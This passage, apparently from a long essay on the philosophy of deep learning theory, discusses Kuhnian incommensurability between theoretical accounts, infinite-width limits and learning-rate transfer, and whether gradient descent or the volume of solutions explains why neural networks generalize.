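The reply does not apply when the circumstances are the same, as they are for the two calculations for modular addition, which describe the same posterior. Chakravartty also allows that scientists may know how a system behaves in various conditions without knowing why, and Morrison's complaint is that physicists lack this explanation. Their arguments are compatible on this point, since successful models of the nucleus need not imply a contradiction, even though physicists may not understand why the models succeed.

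### Kuhn and Davidson on incommensurability

Some pluralists think that perspectives differ too deeply for this kind of reconciliation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasok Chang argues that perspectives are typically incommensurable. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made this term famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). It comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. We can still compare the two lengths as precisely as we like. Kuhn likewise thought that incommensurable theories could be compared.

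His idea has three strands, which don't always occur together.

- **Meanings.** A word can change its meaning when a theory changes. Newton's "mass" is conserved, while Einstein's is interchangeable with energy.
- **Standards.** Scientists can disagree about which questions a theory should answer. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contain a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's new chemistry had no phlogiston, and for a long time it had no answer to that question either.
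- **Classifications.** Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth. In later work, Kuhn argued that the kinds in one scientific vocabulary may contain one another but may not partly overlap, so scientists can't simply add the old category of planets to the new one.

Donald Davidson attacked the idea in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). If we couldn't translate any of what some speakers said, he argued, we would have no reason to think they were expressing beliefs. If we can translate most of it, we do so by assuming that they agree with us about most things. Any remaining disagreement could be a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and nothing determines which. He also noted that Kuhn explains pre-revolutionary science in modern language. Kuhn replied in 1983 that a historian can learn an old vocabulary, as a child learns a first language,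 without finding a modern equivalent for each term.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In kernel theory, the features are the coordinates of a function φ that turns each input into a list of numbers. The kernel adds up their products:

K(x, z) = φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + φ₂(x)φ₂(z) + …

Replacing φ₁ and φ₂ with (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 and (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2 leaves the kernel and all its predictions unchanged. Individual features therefore have no special status in this theory.

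In interpretability research, a feature is usually a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in a layer's activations. If φ₁ responds to fur and φ₂ to wheels, each of the replacements responds to both. A researcher reading individual neurons would see two clear features become two confusing ones, while a kernel theorist would see no change. Conversely, in the four-parameter network with a starting value of 0.1, the kernel changes a great deal, but the network still represents only its original two inputs.

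Davidson's objection works well here, because each group can state the other's claim. An interpretability researcher can measure whether the kernel changed, and a kernel theorist can check whether a direction responds to fur. Translation between the kernel account and interpretability is incomplete in only one respect, which is that researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of which directions count as meaningful. The five accounts themselves can be translated into one another, at least for their central quantities. They share definitions of the loss, the parameters and the test error, and some of their terms have exact translations, as with free energy and code length, though everyday words such as "simple" translate less reliably.

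### Three standards for an explanation

Researchers have different standards for explaining a result such as Inception's test error of 14.25%. A theorist who works on worst-case bounds may be satisfied with a proof that, for any source of data, the error is very unlikely to exceed 40%. A physicist would prefer a calculation that gives about 14% for typical data and predicts how the error falls as the training set grows, even if it relies on an unproved approximation. Someone looking for a mechanism wants to know which training steps produced weights that work on new images, and might accept an answer without any numbers.

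A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. A bound of 40% doesn't help the physicist, and the theorist may reject the prediction of 14% because it comes with no guarantee. More data about Inception wouldn't settle whose explanation is better, because they agree about the data.

Researchers with incommensurable standards can still correct each other's mistakes. Zhang and Louis criticized tight compression bounds using measured training errors, which a defender of the bounds can check. Similarly, Massimi points out that Newton's measurements would not count as precise in modern particle physics, but that both Newton and modern physicists use precision to judge scientific claims. Incommensurable standards are therefore a reason to keep several kinds of explanation, but not to keep two conflicting values for the same test error.

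### Classifications that cut across one another

Theorists also sort networks in different ways. The versions of the four-parameter network with squares and with cubes give a simple example.

| Network | Where training ends on the single example | Learning coefficient if the truth is (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, very small start | Near (0, 1) | 1 |
| Squares, very large start | Near (0.4, 0.8) | 1 |
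| Cubes, very small start | Near (0, 1) | 5/6 |
| Cubes, very large start | Near (0.4, 0.8) | 5/6 |

A researcher on implicit bias would group the networks by starting size, and a singular learning theorist by whether they use squares or cubes. The groups partly overlap. Kuhn's rule forbids this within one vocabulary, but the overlap is harmless here because the labels describe different properties. A network can end near the sparse solution and have a learning coefficient of 5/6, just as a ball can be red and heavy.

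Confusion arises when two classifications use the same name for different categories. A two-layer network whose output multiplier stays at 100 as its width grows counts as learning features under Yang and Hu's theorem, but an experimenter who measures how far its weights move may find so little movement that "kernel regime" seems the better description. Both definitions are reasonable, and their categories overlap without either containing the other. The classifications are therefore only partly incommensurable, and the problem is easy to fix. If the experimenter reports the width, the multiplier and the distance the weights moved, a theorist can classify the network under either definition.

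## Whether infinite limits describe networks of real size

Yang and Hu's theorem classifies sequences of ever wider networks, but an engineer trains a single network of fixed width. Every account except compression relies on a limit that no actual network reaches, so supporters of these accounts need a reason to think the results carry over to real networks. The evidence suggests that whether they do depends on the quantity measured, since a network can be close to a limit in one respect and far from it in another.

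### Approximations and idealizations

Physicists have the same problem when they treat a kettle as containing infinitely many molecules. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of using such a limit. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. For example, a bacterial colony grows roughly exponentially, and this approximation improves as the colony gets larger. But an infinite colony is not a useful idealization, because the growth law then reduces to "infinity equals infinity".

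Even when a limiting system exists, its properties can differ from the values that the finite systems' properties approach. Suppose we stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction to make a longer and longer ellipsoid. When the ellipsoid is ten times as long as it is wide, the ratio of its surface area to its volume is 2.37, and as it lengthens further the ratio tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself tends to an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation of the ratio for long ellipsoids, but the infinite cylinder is a poor idealization for finding it.

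Accounts of deep learning use limits in both ways. The mean-field account has a limiting system, an infinite network described by a distribution over neurons. The λ log n term in singular learning theory is more like the growth law for bacteria, because it describes how the free energy grows with the number of examples but is infinite for an infinite data set.

The kernel limit is easy to misread because the weights' movements shrink but still add up to a change in the output. The philosophy paper *unlocking limits* uses "key" to mean a rule that translates a model's features into claims about its target. For the kernel limit, the key should translate "the weights don't move" into "each weight moves less in a wider network".

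Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that the behaviour physicists derive at infinity should already appear, in a weaker form, before the limit is reached. He illustrates this with a function that equals Nx between −1/N and 1/N, −1 to the left of that interval and +1 to the right. The function is continuous for every finite N, but its limit jumps at zero. The limit is thus wrong about whether the function jumps at any finite N, but its value at x = 0.01 is exactly right once N reaches 100. Butterfield therefore justifies infinite models by their convenience and their accuracy for the quantities that matter.

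Yang and Hu's distinction between fixed and changing features is also sharp only in the infinite-width limit. An experimenter would apply Butterfield's test by measuring how much the features change at several widths and checking whether that change shrinks or settles at a steady value as width increases.

### Five limits and their order

| What changes | What stays fixed | Main use | How practice differs |
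|---|---|---|---|
| Width goes to infinity | Data and number of training steps | Kernel and mean-field accounts | Data sets are usually much larger than the width |
| Number of examples goes to infinity | Network | Singular learning theory | Overparameterized networks often have fewer examples than parameters |
| Width and data grow together | Their ratio, or a similar one | Average-case calculations from physics | Real data and architectures are more complicated |
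| Step size goes to zero | Step size times number of steps | Implicit bias, and much of the infinite-width theory | Steps can be large enough to cause oscillations |
| Training time goes to infinity | Network and data | Implicit bias | Training stops |

The order in which a theorist takes two limits can change the result. In the earlier example of linear regression with d independent inputs and n examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm has coefficients that are, on average, a fraction

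min(n/d, 1)

of their true values. If d goes to infinity first, the fraction is 0. If n goes to infinity first, it is 1. If both grow with d always equal to 2n, it stays at 1/2. A model with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 examples could belong to any of these sequences, but only the last gives the right answer for it.

Simon and colleagues report that many limits in machine learning depend on a ratio in this way, although width and depth can grow in either order under a sensible scaling. They also point out that an infinitely large network can fit any fixed data set perfectly, so this limit can't describe how error falls as models grow. Theorists have two competing limits for depth alone. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth makes signals change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes them change randomly. Transformers scaled in these two ways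 reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more.

The limit of zero step size fails to describe at least one quantity, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss. Cohen and co-workers trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, and the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.01, then 2/η is 200, and a curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than the last. Gradient flow, the limit of zero step size, has no such threshold because 2/η becomes infinite as η goes to zero.

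Later work by the same group found that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely matches the averaged path of training. The limit of zero step size therefore gives the wrong sharpness for these networks but is still a good starting point for predicting their path.

### Networks compared with kernels

The kernel account accurately predicts the test error of networks that stay close to their starting weights. Simon and colleagues mention evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, takes place near this kernel regime. But the account is less accurate for networks that learn features. Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2022 to show that it often overestimates how many examples such networks need. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found that they performed worse deep in the kernel regime than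 at standard initialization.

Newer theories let width and data grow together. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculate the lowest average error any learner could achieve when the answers come from a random network of the same shape as the learner. The width grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network, and the number of examples grows as the square of the number of inputs, so the number of examples stays comparable to the number of weights.

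In one comparison, an optimally trained network with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units and 11,325 weights had a lower error than a model with about three times as many adjustable weights. That model had about 33,750 fixed random features, and only its output weights could change. The network also did better than an optimally regularized kernel.

This result depends on the amount of data. Earlier theories show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the width, feature learning has a limited effect and the network becomes equivalent to an optimally regularized kernel. A network with 75 hidden units may therefore resemble a kernel when trained on a hundred examples but not on ten thousand.

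The network with three layers of 512 units in the random-label experiment falls between these cases. It has far more training examples than units in a layer, but the number of examples is only about 3% of the number of parameters. Large language models may be closer to the regime that Barbier and colleagues study, because the most efficient way to scale them increases data and parameters in equal proportion.

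This theory predicts the best achievable error, which ordinary training may not reach. Barbier and colleagues measured that error by starting their sampling algorithm close to the correct weights. The theory also predicts worse solutions that can trap practical algorithms, but it does not describe how learning proceeds.

### Why a learning rate transfers

The feature-learning limit has had its clearest practical success with hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best learning rate for a network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192 under the maximal update scaling, but not under standard scaling. Reusing a narrow network's settings for a wider one is called hyperparameter transfer.

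Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proves that the best learning rate converges for linear networks of any depth, if the data and the number of steps stay fixed. The simplest case has one training example (x, y) and one step. If L layers are trainable, the output after the step is a polynomial in the learning rate:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L

Under the maximal update scaling, f₀ and all coefficients from φ₂ onwards vanish as the width N grows. The remaining coefficient, φ₁, tends to Ly|x|²/d, where d is the number of inputs. The best learning rate makes the output equal to y, so it tends to d/(L|x|²), which doesn't depend on the width. With three trainable layers and |x|² = d, this limit is 1/3. At width N, the best rate differs from the limit by at most order 1/√N.

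Under standard scaling, the best learning rate instead falls to zero as width increases, and under kernel scaling it grows without limit. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds the same contrast between the kernel and maximal update scalings in a theory where width grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Convergence alone doesn't make transfer useful, because the best learning rate might settle only at enormous widths. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, therefore compare how quickly different quantities converge. Suppose that at width N, the best learning rate and the best loss both differ from their limits by 1/√N. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the narrow network's rate in a wide network raises the loss in proportion to the square of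 the rate's error, or by about 1/N. If the narrow network has width 10,000, its best loss is still 0.01 from the limit, but using its rate in the wide network raises that network's loss by only about 0.0001. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer "fast" when this increase shrinks faster than the gap between the best loss and its limit.

They tested this on a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, with widths from 128 to 2,048. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width. The gap between the loss and its estimated limit shrank as N^−0.52, where N is the width, so it was about four times as large at width 128 as at width 2,048. The width-128 network was therefore near the limit for its best learning rate, but not for its loss.

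Ghosh and colleagues suggest an explanation. They split the drop in loss at each training step among directions of movement in each weight matrix. The 60 most important directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks but had little effect on the best learning rate. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the part of the improvement that was stable across widths corresponded to easy images, and the part that changed with width corresponded to hard ones. This could explain why transfer works at widths far below the size of the data set, although Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative.

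Learning rates transfer less well in some other settings. With Muon, an optimizer that spreads the improvement over many more directions, the best learning rate at width 128 was no longer optimal for the widest transformers. Another network was trained to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball, a task that requires great width. Its best learning rate kept drifting as width grew, and the estimated extra loss from transferring the rate shrank no faster than the gap in the loss. In a third case, the best rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192, so anyone who had tested only narrower networks would have wrongly concluded that it had settled.

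### Longer training

These infinite-width results hold the number of steps fixed, whereas engineers usually train larger models for longer. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, let both grow in a linear network with one trainable layer. After T steps, the cost of borrowing a learning rate, relative to the gap in the loss, is proportional to

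T/√N

The number of steps, T, matters because a small error in the learning rate compounds over the run. The ratio vanishes if the width N goes to infinity first, but not if T grows as fast as √N.

Sakai and Imaizumi prove that transfer is fast as long as the number of training steps T grows more slowly than √N, where N is the width. At width 10,000, √N is 100, while practical runs often last many thousands of steps. Transfer may still work in such runs, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments with a variant of the maximal update scaling, *u-μP* (2024) found that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths but drifted slightly with the number of steps and more with depth.

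### Correct predictions and correct mechanisms

An account can describe a network inaccurately and still identify the right mechanism. In the four-parameter network, the limit of very small starting values gives slightly wrong coefficients for a starting value of 0.1, but in both cases the mechanism is that the larger input's parameters grow faster. We can check this by swapping the sizes of the two inputs, which reverses the preference at either starting value.

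Conversely, a prediction from an infinite limit can hold even when the assumptions used to derive it fail, as happens with hyperparameter transfer under the maximal update scaling. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation of this scaling assumes a fixed data set and a number of steps that stays finite as the width goes to infinity. Practical runs use many more steps than units of width, and more data for larger models. The derivation also assumes that weight updates align fully with the activations they act on, which doesn't happen even late in training.

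To find out why, they trained transformers with all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate their version of standard scaling from the maximal update scaling. Almost all the advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. This change alone made standard scaling transfer about as well as the maximal update scaling. When they lowered the embedding layer's learning rate in the maximal update scaling, training became unstable again.

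The higher embedding rate is one of the four changes that the infinite-width theory prescribes, so this result doesn't refute the whole derivation. But the other three changes contributed little, so successful transfer is weak evidence for the theory's other prescriptions. The experiment doesn't test the theory's rule for the hidden layers, because Kalra and Barkeshli's version of standard scaling already used it.

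Norton similarly points out that a clay brick can show us how a wooden block stacks but not how it floats. A limit that gives accurate learning rates may not give accurate losses or the right features. Zhao likewise notes that a theorem about the kernel regime may explain why a wide network's training converges without explaining what features it learns.

### Evidence against a limit

To test an infinite limit, an experimenter needs to measure how the prediction error changes as the network grows, and to increase the data and the number of training steps as engineers do in practice. A bad prediction at one width may only mean that the network is too small. Predictions that hold over a limited range may also fail outside it, as the sudden shift at width 8,192 illustrates.

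Simon and colleagues describe a more general assumption behind the use of limits, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and that finite size usually makes performance worse but saves data, memory and computation. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. A benefit from large training steps might not count, because adding a curvature penalty to gradient flow could reproduce it.

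The decisive evidence against a particular limit would be an error that stops shrinking, or grows, as the network gets larger. For example, if features move by a similar amount during training however large the network is, the fixed-kernel limit is wrong for those networks at any size. Vaintrob expects the estimated learning coefficient not to level off, which would be the corresponding evidence against the limit used in singular learning theory.

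## Whether the optimizer or the volume of solutions selects the function

In the four-parameter network, a larger starting value led training to a different function while the posterior stayed the same, so the optimizer must have caused the change. In larger networks, the cause is less clear. Many researchers think the implicit bias of gradient descent selects solutions that generalize, while supporters of the volume hypothesis think these solutions are so common that random guessing would find them too.

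### The maximum-margin theorem

The best-known theorem supporting selection by the optimizer concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. If one boundary separates the training examples perfectly, many others usually do too. The margin of a boundary is its distance from the nearest training example. Soudry and co-workers proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the boundary with the largest margin, although the loss has no explicit term for the margin.

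A small example shows how this happens. A classifier answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and its training set has a yes at (1, 0) and a no at (−3, −1). The boundary with the largest margin is vertical, which means w₂/w₁ = 0. Suppose that both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow on the loss

e^(−w₁) + e^(−3w₁−w₂)

This is close to the usual loss once the classifier is confident. The loss is never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing, and the second term shrinks much faster than the first because its example is farther from the boundary. The weight w₂ depends only on the second term and levels off at (1/7) ln(9/2), or about 0.21, while w₁ grows like ln t, where t is the training time. The ratio w₂/w₁ starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.031 at t = 1,000 and 0.016 at t = 1,000,000.

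The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the training time, so squaring the training time only halves it. The general theorem has the same rate, so the bias keeps changing the classifier long after it gets every training example right. The theorem only suggests a mechanism for most neural networks, because they are not linear classifiers.

### Comparing training with the posterior

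The case for volume began with the observation that very different training methods give similar results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes 13 ways of training one image classifier, two of them without gradients. All 13 resulting networks generalized far better than a linear model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it with several methods that don't use gradients. The simplest, guess and check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy "comparable to SGD" (stochastic gradient descent).

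A network drawn with random weights and kept only if it fits the training data is an exact draw from a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the distribution of the random weights, and the likelihood is one for networks that fit the data and zero for the rest. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this posterior with the results of training. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions.

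Researchers trained a network up to a million times and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with the posterior, which is the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training data. Drawing random networks until some fit all 10,000 examples would be infeasible, so they estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the posterior.

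Mingard and colleagues explain the match by how widely the volumes vary. Posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data span hundreds of orders of magnitude. Even if the set of starting points from which training reaches a function differed greatly in size from the function's volume, training would still find the same functions most often.

The average errors alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because the kernel account of gradient descent predicted an error of 1.69% for the same task, at least as close to the measured value as the posterior's. The probabilities of individual functions favour the posterior more clearly. In 97.7% of the training runs, the network learned a function that also appeared in the posterior sample, compared with 65.8% for the kernel sample.

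The match weakened when they gave 20% of the training images random labels. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks but 5.8% for the posterior, and only 24.3% of training runs ended in a function that both methods found. They attribute this to the posterior favouring particular functions less strongly. Whatever the reason, the optimizer strongly affected which functions were found in this experiment, and it made generalization worse.

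Mingard and colleagues think that volume explains why overparameterized networks generalize at all, and that the optimizer's settings matter mainly for how tuning improves them. In one experiment, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The increase is small compared with the 50% error of guessing, but it more than doubles the number of mistakes. Whether the optimizer is a secondary cause therefore depends on whether we compare the network with guessing or with another trained network.

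### Guessing with up to 32 examples

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guess-and-check comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a flaw in the original. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the networks first fit the data. The gradient is then tiny too, and training almost stops before the margin can grow.

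Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and found another 2,000 by guessing.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from large starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Changing the scale of the weights doesn't help guess and check, because in these networks of rectified linear units, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, almost all of them improved, so gradient descent was moving away from typical solutions towards better ones.

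This is direct evidence that the optimizer matters, but volume alone raised the guessed networks' accuracy from chance (about 50%) to 82.8%. Well-initialized gradient descent added another 13.5 points.

Widening the networks helped gradient descent and produced larger margins, as expected if something like the maximum-margin theorem held for them. The extra width made little difference to the guessed networks. Extra depth made the guessed networks worse and either hurt gradient descent or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They note that depth may help when there is more data.

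The guessing experiments stop at 32 examples because larger sets would take too many guesses. A random set of yes-or-no answers matches 16 labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

### Proofs for matrix factorization

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results about guessing in a simpler problem. The learner must reconstruct a matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. It writes the matrix as a product of two or more weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function between them. The width is the inner dimension of the product, and the depth is the number of factors.

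The first theorem shows that guessing gets worse with width, until the guessed solutions are no better than random weights chosen without the data. When the width is very large, the entries of a product of random matrices behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Suppose the measurements reveal 15 of the 25 entries of a 5-by-5 matrix. If the entries are independent, a guess that gets those 15 right is no more likely than any other to get the remaining 10 right. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers a low-rank matrix when there are two factors, no nonlinearity and suitable measurements.

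The first theorem doesn't contradict the good results from Mingard and colleagues' very wide networks. In the matrix problem, each column is the output for a different input, and these inputs are perpendicular to one another. The theorem also assumes an antisymmetric nonlinear function, such as tanh, which makes a very wide random network's outputs for perpendicular inputs independent. Images of digits overlap heavily, so the network's output for one image gives information about its outputs for others.

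The second theorem is that guessing gets better with depth. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. If the true matrix also has rank one, guesses that fit the measurements are therefore likely to be right about the rest. The probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. The theorem assumes a true matrix of rank one and no nonlinearity, so it covers a case where the prior suits the target especially well.

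Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in simulations. Their theorems show that neither side can be right about every network, and that volume helps only when the architecture makes solutions like the true one common.

### Larger data sets

Evidence for volume also comes from methods that physicists use to count the states of a material. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among weights that fitted the training points, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several tasks. Typical weights with low training loss generalized as well as or better than those found by stochastic gradient descent, although the advantage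 faded in a network of width 1,000.

Related work suggests that gradient descent can find solutions that generalize worse than a typical one. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to cooling a liquid so quickly that it sets as a glass. On this view, gradient descent lowers the loss too fast and traps the network in solutions that don't generalize. An optimizer based on the counting method removed the delay in generalization.

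Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that Peleg and Hein disagree with Yang and colleagues because the two groups used different amounts of data. To test this, they studied convolutional networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of these networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, which physicists would call a density of states.

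An ordinary random walk through the weights would almost never visit a rare combination of accuracies. The Wang–Landau algorithm makes the walk avoid common combinations:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is more than one. Otherwise, undo it.
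4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

Suppose one combination contains 999 networks and another contains one. At first the walk spends nearly all its time in the larger combination, but each visit raises that combination's estimate and makes further visits less likely. The visits even out only when the two estimates are in a ratio of about 999 to 1, so the final estimates are proportional to the true counts.

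Pakman and colleagues then looked at networks that fitted all the training data and found their most common test accuracy. Because the number of such networks falls very quickly on either side of this value, a random draw would almost certainly land close to it. They compared this accuracy with that of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either all the data at each step or small random batches. The table gives the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling, in percentage points, for 30, 300 and 600 training images. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images in ten classes.

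| Data and network | All data at each step: 30 / 300 / 600 images | Random batches: 30 / 300 / 600 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
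| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve grew, three of them by about a point or less. The fourth, for the deeper network trained on MNIST with all the data at each step, grew by 4.3 points, but accuracy in that setting varied between training runs by about as much. These increases therefore don't show a reversal, though they leave the trend beyond 300 images uncertain.

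The choice of measure also matters, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, increasing the number of images from 30 to 600 raised the accuracy of random sampling from 28.5% to 75.0% and that of full-data gradient descent from 58.7% to 88.5%. The gap in percentage points shrank, but gradient descent went from making 42% fewer errors than random sampling to making 54% fewer. Measured by this relative reduction in errors, its advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

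The amount of data may not explain the earlier studies' disagreement either. Yang and colleagues' test on handwritten digits used only 250 training images, fewer than the 300 at which gradient descent still had a clear advantage in Pakman and colleagues' networks. But Yang and colleagues' network had 362 parameters, or about 1.4 per image, while Pakman and colleagues' networks always had more than 120 per image. The ratio of parameters to data might explain the disagreement better, which would fit the fading advantage in Yang and colleagues' wide network. Pakman and colleagues' use of binary weights is another possible reason.

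Pakman and colleagues call the biases of the architecture and the optimizer complementary, meaning that both contribute to generalization in proportions that depend on the amount of data. On the complementary view of the five accounts, each account answers its own question, whereas these two biases both affect the same test accuracy. With 600 MNIST images, random sampling raises the base network's test accuracy from the 10% expected from guessing to 75.0%, and full-batch gradient descent adds 13.5 points. Most of the difference between true and random labels therefore arises without the optimizer, but volume doesn't make the optimizer irrelevant, because changing the training method still changes the result.

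### Whether the volume hypothesis is a tautology

Pakman and colleagues also warn that, as a basic explanation, volume is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a network generalizes depends on the new data as well as the training set. If we kept the training images but changed the correct answers for all other images, the same weights would fit the training data and fill the same volume, but the ones that used to generalize would now fail. The training set and the architecture therefore don't determine how much of the volume generalizes. If we do specify the new data, we only repeat the fact we wanted to explain when we say that random solutions generalize because most solutions do.

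The objection is right about guess and check, but the hypothesis also includes the claim that gradient descent does about as well as a random draw. That claim is testable, and it was false with 16 or 30 examples. The hypothesis doesn't explain why good solutions are common. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which one can define without referring to test data. They cite a 2025 study in which Mingard and co-workers found that the probability of a random network expressing a function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Changing the random weights so that networks behaved more chaotically weakened this bias and harmed generalization, which supports the idea that the bias is a cause of generalization. The explanation still depends on natural data favouring functions that are simple in the relevant sense.

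### A test on large networks

Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, can't work for large networks with continuous weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000. They measured how far they could move from the trained weights in random directions before the model's behaviour changed. They also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to fit its training data but fail on other images. The region of weights around it that produced the same behaviour was smaller than the region around a normally trained classifier, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

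*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) used a similar method to study why small data sets lead to worse networks. Weights from training on all of MNIST also fit a 1% subset of it, and they generalize much better than weights from training on the subset. But they occupy far less volume among the solutions for the subset, which could explain why training on the subset never reaches them. In modular arithmetic and one other task, however, the weights from training on the subset had less volume than those from training on the full data set.

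Both studies measure the space around one solution at a time. A type of solution can be common because it has many small regions, so these measurements don't give the total volume that the hypothesis concerns.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) had noted that training would sample this way if the noise from random batches were constant and equally strong in every direction, but in practice the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more realistic, that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume but may not spread evenly within it.

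A decisive experiment would compare ordinary training with posterior samples in the same large network. One way is to run a sampler twice, starting once from a normally trained network and once from a network that fits the same training data but fails on new images. If the two runs don't settle at the same test accuracy, the sampler hasn't run long enough. If they settle at the accuracy of ordinary training, volume is enough to explain that accuracy. If they settle at a lower accuracy, the optimizer found an unusually good solution.

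The experimenter would have to use standard starting weights, to avoid the flaw Peleg and Hein found, and vary the number of examples and the number of parameters separately. Repeating the test with some wrong labels would show whether the large difference Mingard and colleagues found also appears in large networks.

The two methods could reach equal accuracy and still find different functions. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating what share of starting weights leads, after training, to a particular behaviour. Comparing that share with the volume of weights that already have the behaviour would test the hypothesis one function at a time.

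## Whether "simple" means the same thing in each account

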